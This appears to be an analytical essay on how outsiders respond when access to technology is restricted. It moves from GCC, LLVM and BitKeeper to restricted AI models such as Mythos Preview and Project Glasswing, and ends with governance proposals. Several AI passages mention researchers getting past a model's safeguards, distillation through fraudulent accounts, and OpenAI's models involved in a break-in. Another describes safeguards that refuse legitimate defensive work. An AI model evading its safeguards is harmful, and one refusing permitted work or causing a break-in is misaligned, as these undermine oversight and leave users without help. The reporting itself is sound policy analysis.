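A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run. Its front end reads the code, and its back end produces the instructions. Around 1989 NeXT had a front end for Objective-C, the language it used for much of its software, and wanted to combine it with the back end of GCC, the GNU Project's compiler.

Jobs asked Stallman whether NeXT could distribute the front end as a closed package and let users link it to GCC themselves. Stallman at first thought this was lawful, but after consulting a lawyer, he told Jobs that the GPL didn't allow it. NeXT released the front end as free software.

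This is Stallman's account, and no court ruled on the question, but it fits NeXT's incentives. Writing a back end would have been a big job for a young company, and since NeXT sold computers, giving away a front end probably cost it few sales. In *Re: Converting the gcc backend to a library?* (2000), Stallman credited the same pressure for GCC's free C++ front end.

### Why did GCC's maintainers hide its internals?

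The GPL applied to NeXT's front end because the front end had to be linked into GCC. Suppose instead that GCC saved its analysis of a program to a file, a proprietary tool improved it, and GCC read the result back in. Kuhn (2009), in *Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception*, explains that the GPL usually wouldn't cover such a tool, just as a word processor that can open Microsoft Word files isn't part of Word. A company could then keep the most valuable part of the compiler to itself.

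The maintainers guarded against this by making GCC hard to take apart. In 2000 Stallman said that the GNU Project would almost certainly refuse changes that made the back end easier to use separately, because they "would endanger our leverage". In *Re: -fdump-translation-unit considered harmful* (2005), he wrote that the project had deliberately avoided many features that might help proprietary software.

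This also hindered people who had no wish to write proprietary software. In the mid-1990s Kuhn, then a graduate student, tried to learn enough about GCC to add an optimisation, but gave up after a few days. Developers of Emacs, GNU's own text editor, wanted to use GCC's analysis of programs to give the editor modern features. One of them complained in *Re: clang vs free software* (Eller, 2014) that the "artificial technical hurdles" did a lot of collateral damage and that it was easier to use a rival compiler.

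The Free Software Foundation, which holds the copyright in GCC, eventually narrowed the restriction. GCC adds small pieces of its own library code to the programs it compiles, and a special exception lets people distribute those programs under any licence. From January 2009, the exception no longer applied to programs compiled using GCC with a proprietary add-on. The Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ* explains that a company could still write such an add-on, but couldn't use it to produce proprietary software. GCC could therefore safely accept plugins, which let outsiders extend it without rewriting it. Kuhn alone spent 188 hours over 16 months drafting the change.

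Some critics missed the change. Joe Buck (2014) pointed out in *Stallman on GCC, LLVM, and copyleft* that Stallman and GCC's developers had settled the legal question as early as 2007. But plugins remained awkward to write because they depended on internal details that changed with each release. Taylor (2014), who had pushed for plugins, admitted in *Re: clang and FSF's strategy* that this had been a technical mistake unrelated to the licence.

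### Why did Apple back a replacement?

Apple bought NeXT in the 1990s and used GCC to compile its software. In 2005 it hired Chris Lattner, who as a student had started LLVM, a set of compiler libraries. LLVM's licence allowed proprietary use, and the libraries were easy to use separately.

Apple didn't immediately set out to leave GCC. In November 2005, Lattner offered GCC's developers an optional version of their compiler that used LLVM as its back end (Lattner, 2005, *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal*). Much of it already worked, and the connecting code was only about 4,000 lines long. Lattner also thought LLVM's developers would agree to give the Free Software Foundation their copyright if GCC adopted LLVM for the long term. But LLVM still lacked important features and supported fewer types of machine than GCC, and the merger never happened.

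Stallman didn't know about the offer until February 2015. In *Re: Contributing LLVM.org patches to gud.el*, Stallman (2015) said he was "stunned" and wished the project had accepted it. Owning the copyright would have let the foundation put later versions of LLVM under the GPL. But Apple could have continued from the earlier versions, which anyone was already free to use, so accepting the offer might not have kept Apple on GCC.

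LLVM still needed its own front end. In July 2007, Lattner announced in *New LLVM C front-end* that Apple was releasing one, called Clang, as open source. By 2011, the project's home page, LLVM's *clang*, described Clang as ready for serious use with C, C++ and Objective-C on the main types of processor. The replacement therefore took about four years from Clang's release, in addition to the earlier work on LLVM and on Clang inside Apple.

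The GPL was only one reason for the effort. According to an early version of LLVM's Clang home page, the developers also wanted clearer error messages, better integration with programming tools, code that was easier to maintain, and a licence compatible with commercial products. In a 2017 interview with Slashdot, Lattner said Clang's biggest advantage over GCC was its modular design. GCC's maintainers had discouraged such a design to protect their leverage, which helped create demand for a rival.

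Once Clang existed, GCC lost most of that leverage. Nvidia, for example, built its proprietary compiler for graphics chips on Clang and LLVM. In a message quoted by Taylor, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that the restrictions might have made sense when GCC had a near monopoly but now only held GCC back. Stallman's own rule for libraries supports this argument. In *Re: clang vs free software*, Stallman (2014) replied that GCC had faced two threats, losing its users to a rival and becoming a base for proprietary software. He thought he had avoided both fairly well until Apple put its resources behind the competition. The policy secured a free Objective-C front end, and for roughly two decades afterwards GCC had no free rival of comparable quality.

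### How did the loss of BitKeeper lead to Git?

BitKeeper was a proprietary version control program, used to track changes to code and combine the work of many developers. Its maker, BitMover, let open-source projects use it for free, and Linus Torvalds adopted it for Linux in February 2002. Webster (2005), in *KernelTrap: No More Free BitKeeper*, relays a report that the pace of Linux development doubled over the next three years, though other things may have contributed.

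*BitKeeper goes open source* (Willis, 2016) describes the conditions of BitKeeper's licence. BitKeeper sent a record of each project's changes to BitMover's servers, and free users could not contribute to any other version-control software. The second condition is an example of the heavy demand a holder of know-how might make to stop members from building their own version while they have access.

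The condition couldn't bind someone who had never accepted it. In early 2005 Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer, worked out how BitKeeper exchanged data and wrote a program to communicate with it. He told St. Pierre, in *BitKeeper and Linux*, that he had written it without using BitKeeper and so had never been subject to its licence. Larry McVoy, who ran BitMover, had no objection to rival products developed independently, but he regarded this as copying. He also said the free version already cost the company about $500,000 a year. In April BitMover announced that it would end the free version in three months, so Torvalds and the other Linux developers lost free access because of something an outsider had done.

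Torvalds announced on April 6 that he was giving up BitKeeper, and in *Kernel SCM saga* (2005) he regretted that no good open-source alternative existed yet. He had already started writing one. By April 7 his program, Git, could track its own code, and about ten days after starting he was using it for Linux. In June he used it to manage a full release of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. That summer he handed Git over to Junio Hamano, an early contributor. Another programmer responded to BitMover's decision by writing Mercurial, a rival to both Git and BitKeeper.

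The task was harder than the ten days suggest. Torvalds recalls in GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025) that he had been thinking about the design for four months while he tried to settle the dispute. The first version was also so crude that only expert users could manage it. In the Linux Foundation's *10 years of git an interview with git creator linus torvalds*, he says that BitKeeper changed how he thought about version control, in particular by giving every developer a full copy of the project. BitMover had kept its code secret, but Torvalds had learned what to build by using the product for three years.

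BitMover's decision to withdraw the free version of BitKeeper led a satisfied user to create Git. By 2016 Git dominated the market, and BitMover released BitKeeper as open source because it could no longer compete.

### Why is code a weak test?

| Outsider and code | Value of the code | Cost of the terms | Time to rebuild | Who could do it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haible, Readline | Easier typing of commands | Publishing CLISP's source, which he came to want anyway | An hour to do without it, longer for an equivalent | A capable programmer | Joined in 1992 |
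| NeXT, GCC | A back end for its main language | Publishing its Objective-C front end | Probably years | A team of compiler specialists | Joined around 1989 |
| Apple, GCC | The compiler for its software | Opening any code it linked to GCC, and working with awkward internals | About four years after Clang's release, plus earlier work | Specialists with a rich employer | Released Clang in 2007 |
| Linux developers, BitKeeper | Much easier merging of changes | No work on rival tools, and a record of changes sent to BitMover | Ten days for a crude version, after four months' thought | An expert, then volunteers | Joined in 2002, rebuilt in 2005 |

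NeXT and Apple faced much the same licence, but Apple had far more money and a promising replacement to build on. This fits the idea that outsiders join when rebuilding is expensive, though four cases can't show how often they join. These four are well known because people argued about them in public, whereas a company that read Readline's licence and left out command editing would have left no record.

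Code is also easier to replace than many other techniques. A programmer needs only a computer, can test each attempt within minutes, and can often see what the original does by using it. Torvalds could recruit volunteers over the internet, whereas India could not make up for its shortage of uranium that way. Losing access to BitKeeper was also a small risk for Torvalds, who expected Linux development to slow down for a while without it but didn't think it would be "a huge deal".

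## How have outsiders responded to restricted access to AI models?

Most organisations that could join a restricted AI programme have done so, while uninvited developers have built their own models. In 2026 Japanese banks, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several Indian organisations sought access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Chinese company Z.ai released models several months behind the best American ones. A competitive AI model takes far more money and computing power to build than Git did, but the best models that anyone can download were still only about four to seven months behind the best restricted ones.

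The organisations that joined agreed to keep Mythos secure and to be careful with what it found. The published terms included no limits on the organisations' own AI development.

### What does structured access let users do?

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an option between publishing an AI model and keeping it private. The developer runs the model on its own computers. Users send requests over the internet and get back answers, such as an essay, a program or a list of flaws in their code. Companies can build products on the service, and some developers let them adapt the model without giving them a copy.

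The user never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. The developer can also withhold its training data and methods, and sometimes the reasoning a model goes through before it answers.

Under structured access, the developer decides who gets an account, what they may use the model for and which requests to block. It also has to stop users from bypassing these controls by modifying or reverse engineering the model. Running the model in the cloud helps with both. The developer can close a customer's account for breaking the rules, or switch off the whole service if the model turns out to be dangerous.

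A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers for good, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But users of a downloaded model gain some security, because nobody can change it or take it away from them. Structured access leaves outsiders dependent on the developer, much as regular payments would.

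### A short history, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. Fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, OpenAI published a paper on how GPT-2 worked but released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Shevlane treats this as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because OpenAI was choosing which files to publish.

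Outsiders built their own versions of the model before OpenAI released it in full in November. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to undermine a laboratory that was trying to be careful. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had offered Leahy nothing, so persuasion alone can sometimes lead a developer to hold back a model. But it has to work on every outsider capable of building one, and it failed with Gokaslan and Cohen.

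OpenAI used structured access for GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. It described the model in May 2020 and began letting selected customers use it through an interface in June. Customers needed OpenAI's approval for their products, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3. A volunteer group called EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to build an open equivalent, but its largest model, released in February 2022, had only 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size in May 2022 and gave researchers the weights on request. Some companies had matched it sooner but, like OpenAI, kept their models closed.

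In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version. On January 20, 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper on its training. *Dependence Day?*, by the French advisory body Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes R1's performance as remarkably close to that of the leading models, despite American restrictions on the best Nvidia chips.

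| What OpenAI withheld | Announcement | Open equivalent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights | February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3's weights | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| o1's reasoning and training method | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

GPT-3 took the longest to match, although OpenAI had published its design. Few organisations could spend millions of dollars training one model, and even fewer wanted to give the result away. OpenAI published much less about o1, but DeepSeek matched it in only four months. OpenAI had announced that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more time to think, so rivals knew which methods to try.

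Similar test scores don't make two models equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Judged by its use in such work, R1 was not a full replacement for o1.

### Can outsiders copy a model by questioning it?

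Structured access still reveals a model's answers, and another developer can use them to train its own model, a method called distillation. The developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Learning from these worked examples usually takes much less computation than finding good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

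Charging for access does little to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview costs $125 per million output tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, 800,000 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each would cost $1 million, which is little to a company that trains leading models. A developer that wants to prevent distillation therefore has to choose its customers carefully and watch for suspicious use.

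AI companies dispute how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later replied that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's R1 can't simply have copied the full reasoning of OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI hid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this complaint, but if its figures are right, the three companies considered Claude's answers valuable enough to justify a large effort to collect them.

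### How far behind are open models?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through an interface its developer controls. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing an open model and finding when closed models first performed as well.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
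| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figure comes from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. It covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that the general lag has grown since May. It also doesn't show that the cybersecurity lag has grown since AISI's tests, because the two organisations measured it differently.

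AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. An attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older Claude models that performed similarly.

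The gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies' copies of the open models, which may perform worse than the originals.

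These lags are counted from a closed model's public release. The developer has the model before then, so its lead is longer than the lag. Open models can also seem to be catching up when they are only keeping pace. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller.

### What did Project Glasswing ask of its members?

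Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and Anthropic decided to withhold it from the public and share it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

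By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

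The members gave up little by accepting these terms, because a bank that wants to find its own flaws has strong reason to protect a tool that could help criminals find them too. The technique was also worth a lot to the members, so by the earlier calculation, one would expect nearly every eligible organisation to join.

Anthropic's advantage was also temporary. In June, the company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was already a partial rival. AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

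### How did Japan, the EU and India get in?

Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Mizuho and SMFG, learned in May that they would get access to Mythos within about two weeks. They heard this at meetings with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a report cited in The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. Under the programme's terms, members use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems and accept restrictions on disclosing what it finds. The Japanese government also acted on its own initiative, not as a condition of access, when it set up a group of 36 organisations, including the Bank of Japan and the local branches of Anthropic and OpenAI, to prepare the financial system for models like Mythos.

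Bessent's part in this suggests that outsiders may have needed approval from Washington as well as Anthropic to join. At the time, no EU government had access, and the White House was reportedly blocking any further expansion.

The EU took longer to get access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, but at the end of the month it offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version.

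European officials had more to bargain with than a Japanese bank did. In August the Commission, the EU's executive, would gain powers to enforce the EU's AI law against the developers of the most capable models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would then make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos if needed. The EU could also turn to OpenAI, which had offered it a model in the spring and in September gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic. ENISA wanted Anthropic's model partly so that it could inspect it.

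Fewer than ten Indian organisations had access to Mythos by early June, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), and the government was trying to get access for more. India's big software companies did not have access. ThePrint reports that two of them, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, had instead used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to test their software for flaws that Mythos might find.

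Indian officials also wanted Anthropic to run its models on computers in India, because they thought banks, telephone networks and other critical services shouldn't depend on systems in another country. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* describes these demands and the government's talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing. Local hosting could make it harder for a foreign government to interrupt the service, but it could also put a copy of the weights where Anthropic had less control over it, which structured access is meant to avoid.

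### What happened when the United States cut off access?

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

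Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers.

For foreign users, the order only denied access, since they could do nothing to regain it. But the government wanted things from Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give officials early access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the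 order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

As it had with encryption in the 1990s, the government won promises from an American company by withholding permission to supply foreigners. The order's contribution is uncertain, because Anthropic already had a testing partnership with the government and says the promises partly reflect that earlier work. The company also had other reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors feared another shutdown.

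Foreign governments first tried to get access back. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (2026). India asked the United States for protection against abrupt cut-offs and, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), received an assurance.

European politicians also called for the continent to build its own AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Nolan also reports that the German politician Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models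 Mean for Europe* (2026), similar calls came from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, the centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders, the Dutch nationalist.

Europe's planned investment is harder to link to the order, because the European Commission announced its main plan on June 3, nine days earlier. The plan aims for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, though the Commission has not settled how to pay for it. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* argues that the order reinforced the distrust of Washington behind the plan. That is plausible, but Europe would have been trying to depend less on American technology anyway.

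Europe can't replace these models quickly. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and Nolan notes that the models of Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, lag behind American ones. Outsiders in this position may complain about the terms and keep using the service for years, though they have more reason to prepare an alternative than they had before June.

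### What did Chinese developers build?

The Chinese security company 360 released a rival tool in June. Z.ai's models are better evidence of how quickly a Chinese developer could catch up, because outside researchers have tested them.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the American order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and released its weights on June 16. Training a leading model takes longer than a day, so the order cannot have prompted Z.ai to build it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In cybersecurity it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

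| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on both tests. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview at the puzzles, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depended on the skill tested. GLM-5.2's safeguards were also inconsistent. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have no stated malicious purpose.

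Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai kept the same base model and improved only the later stages of training, which more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. The new model scored 54.4 percent in Z.ai's own tests, published in *GLM-5.3*. CAISI measured a similar 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, though the two organisations ran the test differently. For the two models both tested, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, Z.ai's figures are two or three points higher than CAISI's. If its figure for GLM-5.3 is too high by a similar amount, the new model would score about 52 percent.

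Z.ai's GLM-5.3 looks weaker in other results. Given six hours per task, it completed 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, while Fable 5 completed 247 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat both at CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but all eight models compared scored between 77 and 85 percent, so the test hardly separates them. Epoch AI combined several tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. Counting back from August, that makes it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

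A model can be dangerous without matching the leading one. Mozilla publishes fixes to the code of its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model first. This resembles Project Glasswing on a much shorter schedule. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

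Some defenders have used a Chinese model because of the safeguards on American ones. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. Such refusals make restricted models less useful to legitimate users, who may prefer a weaker but less restricted model.

### What would have happened without the restriction?

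Z.ai would probably have built much the same models if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. It had been releasing GLM models since 2021. GLM-5 came out in February, before Anthropic had restricted anything, and a study described in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* put it 5.7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. Later estimates for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 range from four to seven months. The tests differ too much to detect a small change, but the restriction doesn't seem to have greatly sped up or slowed Z.ai's progress.

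Chinese laboratories were also denied access outright rather than offered it in exchange for accepting safety rules. Anthropic's terms have barred companies under Chinese control since September 2025, and the United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on an export blacklist in January 2025. These laboratories' progress can therefore help measure Anthropic's lead, but not their willingness to accept safety rules.

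The restriction may still have slowed other developers a little by limiting distillation. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly, they could have started training on its answers in April. They could train on Fable 5's answers once it returned in July, six weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. All of GLM-5.3's gains came from the stage of training in which a developer would use another model's answers. But according to Axios, Z.ai also had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and test scores can't show how much each method contributed.

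In other ways the restriction may have helped Z.ai. Every rival learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could find thousands of serious flaws, just as they had learned from its December announcement with OpenAI that there were cryptographic weaknesses to find. Restrictions may also have driven customers to Z.ai. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open models became more attractive as American companies and their government tightened control, and notes that GLM-5.2 could do similar work for as little as a quarter of the price. Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold between January and July, but its revenue had been doubling every year since 2022, so Anthropic's restrictions can explain only part of its success.

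The clearest benefit of the restriction was that it gave defenders time. Glasswing's members found 10,000 flaws before the public could use a model with the same abilities. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them, so a few months' head start won't protect organisations that are slow to install repairs.

### Does joining a defence programme mean accepting limits?

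Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined Project Glasswing, although they build AI models that compete with Claude. They could join because membership did not restrict their own research. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, but members can still train rival models on other data, at any speed and without inspection.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared standard with these companies. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Developers would then agree on how to respond. The standard is closer to a common safety rule than anything in Glasswing's terms, but it is voluntary. It came out of the dispute with the government, and Anthropic did not make it a condition of access to Mythos.

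The participation of about 200 organisations in the programme is therefore weak evidence that a rival laboratory would accept limits on its research. A bank gives up little by using Mythos under Anthropic's rules today, since it can switch to an open model when a good enough one appears. A laboratory that stopped training new models would fall further behind every month, and it couldn't recover that time by leaving the agreement. It would want far more in return than early use of a model whose abilities it expects to match within a year.

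## Which AI know-how could be held back to secure cooperation, and on what terms?

A holder that wants a rival laboratory to change its conduct could offer capability know-how, such as a cheaper way to train models. Safety know-how usually gives little leverage, because the holder has good reason to share it even with a rival that refuses the terms. Most published proposals for AI offer something other than know-how, such as markets, chips or finished systems.

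### What do the proposals offer?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips and models. The plan borrows from aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's government falls short of international safety standards.

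To keep its certificate, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Governments normally have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, but under these laws punishment would be the default unless they acted together to stop it. That would help with the weakness in the Kyoto simulation, where the European Union would have backed down from shutting out the United States. Know-how plays a small part in the plan. Leading regulators would decide what technical information to share with new regulators abroad, and might exchange experts with them. The main thing at stake is trade, which is harder to replace than know-how because a country can develop a training method itself but can't recreate the American market.

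Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, come closer to proposing an offer of know-how. They list information about training methods among the things leading countries could share, along with computing power, data, access to models and money. Leading countries could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. They also warn that a leading country might break its promise and leave recipients more dependent than before, and that sharing a technique might bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to start racing. Sharing money is less likely to start a race, although a recipient could spend it on AI research.

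In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) makes advanced chips the main incentive to cooperate. Chips are more like reactor fuel than know-how, because a country that cannot make them has to keep buying new ones.

AI safety researchers have also discussed a much looser arrangement. Those most worried about the risks would share new capability ideas with each other first, either in restricted online discussions or in writing that only someone versed in safety research could follow. Outsiders who wanted the ideas would have to learn the safety arguments, and some might come to agree with them. In an earlier version, a central authority would have collected the ideas and passed them to one trusted team, but it would have found it very hard to recognise good ideas early and decide who could see them.

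| Proposal | What outsiders get | Who they are | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Trade in AI products, chips and models | Countries | Regulate AI to a common standard | An international body checks governments, which check companies |
| Benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Computing power, training methods, models or money | Mainly countries without leading AI companies | Join a safety agreement, in the conditional version | Depends on the agreement |
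| Chip access (Belfield) | Advanced chips | Countries | Accept common rules and monitoring | An international AI agency |
| Selective sharing among researchers | Capability ideas | Individual researchers | Learn the safety arguments | Nobody, beyond deciding whom to trust |
| Project Glasswing (2026) | Use of a restricted model | Organisations that run or maintain critical software | Keep the model and its findings secure | Anthropic |

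Selective sharing has the weakest terms, because understanding a safety argument doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A reader could also rewrite an idea in plain language and publish it.

The proposals for countries have to address the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear know-how. Under their plan, a country's own regulator would inspect its laboratories, and the international body would audit the regulator. This would protect secrets, but other countries would have to trust each government to be strict with its own leading companies.

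Countries with little AI industry may find certification expensive, so Trager and colleagues would let them use the international body's inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly suggests that if future rules restrict access to advanced AI in countries with inadequate regulation, helping those countries meet safety standards could give them more access. These countries probably have the most to gain. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits. But countries that could build a dangerous system themselves need this help least, and their restraint matters most.

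### Should safety know-how ever be a bargaining chip?

Suppose that an outside laboratory's system has a 4 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident. A safety technique would lower the risk to 2 percent, and the technique combined with inspections would lower it to 1 percent. The numbers are invented. The holder can give the technique away, or offer it only if the laboratory admits inspectors. If the laboratory accepts with probability *q*, the conditional offer leaves an average risk of

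*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 percent.

This is below 2 percent only if *q* is above two-thirds, so a holder less confident of acceptance than that does better by giving the technique away.

Even a confident holder may fail to get inspectors admitted, because if the laboratory refuses, the holder can still cut the risk from 4 to 2 percent by handing over the technique. A laboratory that expects to receive the technique anyway has no reason to let inspectors in.

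The calculation changes if the technique also makes the system more useful, so that the laboratory deploys it more widely. Suppose sharing without inspections would now lower the risk only to 3.5 percent. The conditional offer is then better if *q* is above one-sixth. If wider use would push the risk above 4 percent, the holder should never share the technique without inspections, so its threat to withhold the technique becomes believable. It can therefore be reasonable to bargain with safety know-how that would encourage dangerous use, but such know-how works much like capability know-how.

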